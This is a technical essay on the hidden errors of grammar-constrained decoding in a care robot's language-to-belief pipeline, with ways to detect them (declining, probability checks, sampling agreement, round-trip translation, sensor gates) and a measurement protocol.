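In programming, constrained decoding can guarantee more than consistency. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, generate scripts for a video game while it is running, so nobody can correct a faulty script before it is used. They give each part of the language a small grammar with slots, which the software fills with the names and types available at that point. Where the script needs a text value, the model can use only variables and functions that yield text. The language also has no null pointers or recursive functions, and it limits loops. They prove that, with these restrictions, every finished script will run without errors and stop.

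The proof covers only finished scripts. The method failed only when the output kept repeating itself and had not ended after 1,500 tokens. It produced 7.64 tokens per second, compared with 18.89 without constraints.

A script can run without errors and still not do what its description says it should. Li and colleagues therefore asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score the results, partly on whether each script matched its description. The constrained model had the highest success rate, but with retries it scored 90 or more in 33 of 80 runs, compared with 38 for unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was scoring its own scripts in that comparison, so the small difference may not mean much.

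### False reports that break no rule

Stronger constraints still check only form, so they can accept a false message. If Alice falls and the model writes `fallen(bob)`, the message is consistent with itself and with the ontology.

A rule can also hide an error. Suppose someone says, "Alice has left the bedroom for the kitchen", and the model begins with `in(alice,bedroom)`. Without the rule in the mask, the model might add `in(alice,kitchen)`, and a validator would detect the contradiction and trigger another attempt. With the rule in the mask, the model can't add the second literal, so the robot receives a consistent message that gives Alice's old location.

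The rules themselves may be wrong. Su and colleagues leave it to the application's developers to write correct ones. If the home installs a stairlift and nobody updates the rule about Bob, no one can tell the robot that he is upstairs, so it wouldn't evacuate him if the bedroom caught fire.

### A correction that the robot can't hear

So far, the one-room rule has applied within a single message. Applying it to the belief base as well seems natural, so that no report can contradict what the agent already believes. If the agent starts with one room for each person, this would also keep its beliefs within the 256 belief sets that satisfy the exclusivity rule.

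But suppose the robot wrongly believes `in(alice,bedroom)`. Someone calls out, "Alice is in the kitchen and the stove is on fire!" After `in(alice,` the model gives a probability of 0.98 to `kitchen` and 0.02 to `bedroom`. The mask removes `kitchen` because it contradicts the belief base, and `bedroom` rises to 1. The alternative is to accept the report and let belief revision, the process by which an agent changes its beliefs to fit new information, remove the old location:

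| | Mask checks the belief base | Agent accepts and revises |
|---|---|---|
| Message | in(alice,bedroom), fire(kitchen) | in(alice,kitchen), fire(kitchen) |
| Beliefs afterwards | Alice in the bedroom, fire in the kitchen | Alice in the kitchen, fire in the kitchen |
| Rule 2 | finds nobody in the kitchen | finds Alice |
| Action | none | evacuate(alice) |

Because of the mask, the agent has taken the correction as confirmation of its mistaken belief. Repeating the sentence can't help, because the mask will block the same word each time. Only a sensor or some other source outside the language model can now correct the belief. Sampling methods that remove the mask's distortion might lead the model to leave out Alice's location, but the agent would still hold the old belief.

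Revision can also fail, because a false report can replace a true belief. If the robot correctly believes that Alice is in the kitchen and the model translates "Alice usually naps in the bedroom" as `in(alice,bedroom)`, the robot loses its true belief about where she is. A mask that checked the belief base would prevent this.

Whether the stored belief or the report is more likely to be wrong depends on the fact. Suppose 10% of stored locations are out of date and the model gets 2% of reported locations wrong, independently. With two rooms, the report is right and the belief wrong in 9.8% of cases (0.10 × 0.98), while the belief is right and the report wrong in 1.8% (0.90 × 0.02). When they conflict, the report is right about 84% of the time. For something that rarely changes, such as whether Bob uses a wheelchair, the stored belief may well be more reliable.

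An agent that receives the conflicting report can take such differences into account and prefer the newer location, ask someone, or keep both locations for the moment. Keeping both is the most cautious choice for rule 2, because the robot will then evacuate Alice if either room burns. However, the engineer must include belief sets with both locations in the model check. Zuppiroli and colleagues describe existing support for this approach. Moreira and colleagues' extension of AgentSpeak can check a new belief against the ontology when the agent adds it, after the language model has finished writing.

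The code that deletes an old location should run before the agent looks for a plan. If the programmer wrote it as another plan for `+in(P,R)`, the agent would select either that plan or the evacuation plan, but not both. The code also has to be part of the program that the model checker examines.

The mask can still enforce facts that will not change while the robot is in use, for example that a kitchen is not a person. It should not enforce beliefs about where people are, whether they have fallen or what they want, because the robot needs reports to correct those beliefs.

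## How can errors be detected once every output is legal?

Masking stops the model from producing literals such as `choking(alice)`, which the validator would have rejected. The designer loses those rejections as a warning and needs other signs that a legal message may be false.

### Letting the model decline

The robot's grammar already includes "none" for sentences that contain nothing the robot can represent, but the model can fail to choose it. ChatBDI uses a distance threshold outside the language model for a similar purpose.

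Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested small Qwen3 models on 200 requests, each in two versions. In one version, a list of ten tools included a suitable one. In the other it did not, and the correct answer was "None". The grammar allowed the ten names and "None". These are the percentages of correct answers in English, first without any constraint and then with the grammar:

| Model | No suitable tool | Suitable tool |
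|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 65.0 → 35.5 | 26.0 → 43.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 77.0 → 50.5 | 33.8 → 45.0 |
| 4 billion | 57.0 → 48.2 | 12.9 → 72.5 |

With the grammar, the models chose the right tool more often but were less likely to decline when they should have. Most of the largest model's gain came from stopping its answer after the first line, which can be done without a grammar. With Korean requests, only the 1.7-billion-parameter model was clearly less likely to decline.

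*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) reports a worse result. Models had to describe public reaction to a social media post from its numbers of likes and replies, without seeing the text of any reply. The grammar allowed "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value in every field. In about 200 trials with five open models, none used this option for the mood, themes or typical reaction, and they invented all three instead. GPT-5.5 used the option every time, though it had the schema only in its prompt and no mask. This is one researcher's study of an unusual task, but it suggests that designers should test whether a small model will ever choose "none".

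A model can also decline too often. If the care robot's model declines wrongly, the robot ignores a real fall. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from some reading questions and added "none of these" as an option to every question. Eleven models answered 10% to 56% of the questions that no longer had a correct answer, and declined 9% to 27% of those that still had one.

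"None" also gives the robot the same message for a remark about the weather and for a report of choking. A second option could separate them:

```
message ::= "none" | item ("," item)*
item    ::= literal | "unclear"
```

The model can now write `fallen(alice),unclear` if Alice has fallen and the sentence contains something else that may matter. A plan triggered by `unclear` could make the robot ask a person to check on her. The engineer would have to add the new plan and messages to the model check. This option won't catch a refusal that the model misses, and Usman's results suggest that small models may rarely use it.

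### The probability that the mask discarded

The software can also use the model's probabilities to detect possible errors. In the fire-drill example, the mask discarded the probability of 0.57 that the model had given to `fire_drill`. This loss lowers DISC's acceptance chance, the share of probability that the mask keeps along the whole path, which is 0.05 for `fire(kitchen)` and 1 for `fallen(alice)`. A program could compute this share for every message and hold any message whose share falls below a threshold.

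This check would also catch the report about Carol, the visitor whose name the grammar doesn't allow, because the mask kept only 0.02 of the probability after `fallen(`. It would not catch `fallen(bob)` if the model had confused the two residents, because both names are legal. It would also miss an omitted refusal, because the end marker is legal after `fallen(alice)`.

False alarms are also likely. If a model gives high probability to `has_fallen` and that predicate is not in the vocabulary, the mask removes that probability even though the model interpreted the sentence correctly. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) attributes many such losses to required quotation marks, separators and field names. Listing the predicates in the prompt should reduce false alarms.

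Another remedy is to count near-synonyms in favour of the permitted labels. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) did this for models that label the emotion or toxicity of online comments. For Qwen3-1.7B on emotions, calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.57 to 0.07. The method compares single tokens, so it wouldn't help with `has_fallen`, whose first token, `has`, doesn't resemble `fallen`.

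Lee measured how much probability the mask discarded at the first token and compared it with how much the grammar harmed each answer. Below about 0.48, the discarded share did not predict harm. Above that, a larger share was associated with more harm. Lee had not planned this analysis, so the threshold needs confirmation. Checking only the first token would also miss the error in the fire drill example, where the mask discards nothing until the second token.

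Some fast engines would also miss this warning because they write forced tokens without running the model. In the robot's grammar, only an opening bracket can follow `fire`, so such an engine writes the bracket without computing how much probability the model would have given to `_drill`. An engineer who wants the warning has to run the model at forced tokens too.

Software should also measure the model's confidence before masking, because masking makes the model look more certain simply by removing options. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that masking consistently lowered entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability.

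Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared several confidence measures on five text-sorting tasks. Their AUROC score is the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over nine open models:

| Source of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.57 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.59–0.66 |
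| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.74 |
| Probabilities of the permitted labels | 0.74–0.77 |

Label probabilities did best, with a score of 0.77, but they still rank nearly a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. The method also compares permitted labels only with one another. That is enough for the fire drill, because `fire(kitchen)` has only 7% of the total probability of the legal outputs. It fails for "Alice took someone else's pills", where the legal outputs had a total probability of 0.04, which the comparison rescales to 1. The robot's software should therefore record both the total probability of the legal outputs and each output's share of it.

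### Comparing with a free draft

A program could run the model once without the mask and once with it, then compare the outputs. For the fire drill, greedy decoding would give `fire_drill` without the mask and `fire(kitchen)` with it, and the difference would alert the robot.

Zhang (2026) proves in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* that, under greedy decoding, a model's free and masked outputs agree on every token until the free model picks one that the mask forbids. If the free output is legal, the masked output is therefore identical, whether or not it is true. When Alice falls and the model freely writes `fallen(bob)`, comparing the two outputs doesn't reveal the error. The engine can get the same information as this comparison from a single run by recording whether the mask ever blocked the model's first choice.

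A draft in ordinary English can reveal more. If it reads "Alice has fallen and doesn't want anyone called" and the message contains only `fallen(alice)`, the second fact is missing. But a person or another program has to notice the difference, and the draft may contain the same mistake as the message, especially if the model sees the draft while writing the literals, as in draft-conditioned decoding. In one arithmetic example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the masked model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.46, but with a draft it gave the right answer a probability close to 1. A wrong draft could presumably make the model just as confident in a wrong answer.

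### Why repeated samples can agree on an error

Another check is to draw several outputs and accept a message only if they all agree. This catches errors that vary from one sample to the next. In the fire-drill example, five masked samples would all match only about 9% of the time, so the robot would usually notice a problem. Taking a majority vote instead would make the error more likely. The vote would choose `fire(kitchen)` 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample, because the mask distorts all five samples in the same direction.

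Checking whether samples agree can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Suppose two models each mistranslate 10% of sentences, and each sentence is sampled five times. The first model has an independent 10% chance of error on each sample, so all five are wrong in only 0.001% of cases. The second always misreads the same 10% of sentences, perhaps because it takes "Bob has gone down to the kitchen" to mean that Bob fell, and never misreads the others. Its five samples agree on each error, so the check catches none of them. An engineer therefore can't tell from the average error rate whether sampling will help.

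Zhang's results are closer to the second case. A parser trained on little data drew eight unconstrained samples for each sentence. For 10.2% of sentences, all eight were invalid, which is 13 times the share that independent failures would produce. These were errors of form, but errors of meaning probably cluster too, since some sentences are harder than others. In an extreme case, Usman found that GPT-5.5 invented an answer in all 40 trials when the schema had no option for missing evidence.

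Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, argue that such checks inherit the biases of the model they check. Their system for medical-device damage reports uses ordinary code to compare dates, identifiers and numbers with the source, and detected over 83% of those the source didn't support. The care robot could similarly check that the sentence mentions every person in the message. This would catch `fallen(bob)` when nobody has mentioned Bob, but would miss `fallen(alice)` when the sentence is "Alice says Bob has fallen". It would also raise a false alarm at "She's on the floor!" because the sentence names no one.

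### Translating the message back

The robot can turn its literals back into a sentence and ask the speaker to confirm it. With only four predicates, a programmer can write fixed sentence templates, so this step needs no language model and can't add errors. Two systems for writing formal specifications, nl2spec and ARTEMIS, ask users to accept or reject parts of a translation or examples of what it allows, according to *claimcheck* (2026).

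The template should state what the robot infers from missing literals. If the model has dropped Alice's refusal of help, she may well say yes to "Alice has fallen in the kitchen" because it sounds correct. "Alice has fallen in the kitchen and has not refused help, so I will call someone" gives her a chance to object. Her answer should come from a button or a simple yes-or-no recogniser, because sending it through the language model could introduce another error. Alice may be unable to answer, so the robot should call for help after a time limit.

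Programs can also do the comparison without a user. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a text into formulas, translates these back into English, then translates the English into formulas again. It then tests whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. An omission can survive this test:

```
sentence             Alice slipped in the kitchen but wants nobody called
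first translation    in(alice,kitchen), fallen(alice)
back into English    Alice has fallen in the kitchen
second translation   in(alice,kitchen), fallen(alice)
result               the translations match, so the message passes
```

The first step dropped the refusal, so the later steps don't receive it. The paper therefore treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient, and discusses also checking whether one text implies the other.

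Published results for round trips are mixed. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 requirements for a dialysis machine passed the round-trip test. That could mean the translations were excellent or that the test missed their errors. *claimcheck* cites a comparison on hand-labelled mathematical statements in which the round trip had an F1 of 0.65 and a competing method had 0.85.

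*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check better suited to omissions. The check looks in the translation for a counterpart to each clause of the original, and vice versa. It would flag "wants nobody called", which has no counterpart in `fallen(alice)`. It would also flag "says she's fine", which the robot has no predicate for, unless the designer set the check to ignore such remarks. The reconstruction score that Tuccio and colleagues use in training could be used similarly while the robot is running.

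### Checking a report before the agent believes it

All the checks so far use the speaker's words or the language model's output. A sensor can provide separate evidence before the agent accepts a belief. This idea predates the use of language models in BDI agents. In *Incorporating PGMs into a BDI Architecture*, Chen, Hong and colleagues used Bayesian networks to reason about an agent's beliefs when the sensors in an industrial control system are noisy. The agent in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) predicts the result of its last action and compares that prediction with what it observes before updating its beliefs. This may catch careless updates, but the same agent makes the prediction and judges the comparison.

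A gate for the care robot would sit between the validator and the belief base. What it could check depends on the predicate:

| Literal | Possible sensor | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| `fire(kitchen)` | Smoke detector | May react late |
| `in(alice,kitchen)` | Motion sensor | Detects a person but not who it is |
| `fallen(alice)` | Floor sensor | Misses some falls and reacts to dropped objects |
| `refuses_help(alice)` | None | Someone has to ask her |

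The gate shouldn't discard every report that a sensor fails to confirm. Suppose 80% of the messages that report a fall are true, and the floor sensor detects 90% of real falls but also reacts in 5% of cases without one. If the sensor's errors are independent of the model's, a confirmed report is true 98.6% of the time (0.72 out of 0.73). An unconfirmed report is still true about 30% of the time (0.08 out of 0.27). The robot should respond to an unconfirmed report by asking or going to look, because rejecting it would leave some people on the floor.

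The containment argument still holds if the gate only delays or drops whole messages, because the open environment can already send any legal message at any step, or none. But to prove that a reported fall eventually leads to a call, the engineer would also need a limit on how long the gate can hold a report. If the programmer writes the gate as plans inside the agent, the model check should include those plans.

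### A measurement protocol for the care robot

To measure how accurately the robot translates what its users say into literals, an engineer needs test sentences from people like the residents and their carers. These should include refusals, denials, and sentences about past events, visitors, and events that the vocabulary can't express. Two people independently write the correct literals for each sentence and settle any differences. The engineer then runs the sentences through the same model, prompt, grammar and engine that the robot will use.

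A single accuracy figure would hide the errors that matter most. This table uses invented results for 400 sentences, 100 of which contain nothing the robot can represent:

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Legal messages | 400 of 400 |
| `in`: correct, omitted, wrongly added | 171, 9, 14 |
| `fallen`: correct, omitted, wrongly added | 114, 6, 16 |
| `fire`: correct, omitted, wrongly added | 39, 1, 9 |
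| `refuses_help`: correct, omitted, wrongly added | 38, 12, 3 |
| "None" when there was nothing to report | 71 of 100 |
| "None" when there was something to report | 9 of 300 |

A wrong name counts as two errors, one omitted literal and one wrongly added literal. Overall, the model wrote 362 of the 390 correct literals (93%), but it omitted 12 of the 50 refusals. In each of those 12 cases, the robot could call for help against someone's wishes. The last two rows need to appear together because a model that always wrote "none" would score perfectly on the first of the two.

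Fifty refusals are also too few for a precise estimate. With 12 omissions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, so the engineer should collect more refusals than ordinary conversation would produce.

The engineer can then test each warning signal on the same sentences, counting how many false messages and how many correct ones it flags. The engineer should also count each type of error separately, because a threshold on discarded probability might catch most of the 29 messages that should have been "none" but almost none of the 12 missing refusals. Lee cautions that grammar engines behave differently from one another, so the engineer should repeat the measurements after changing the engine, model, prompt or vocabulary.
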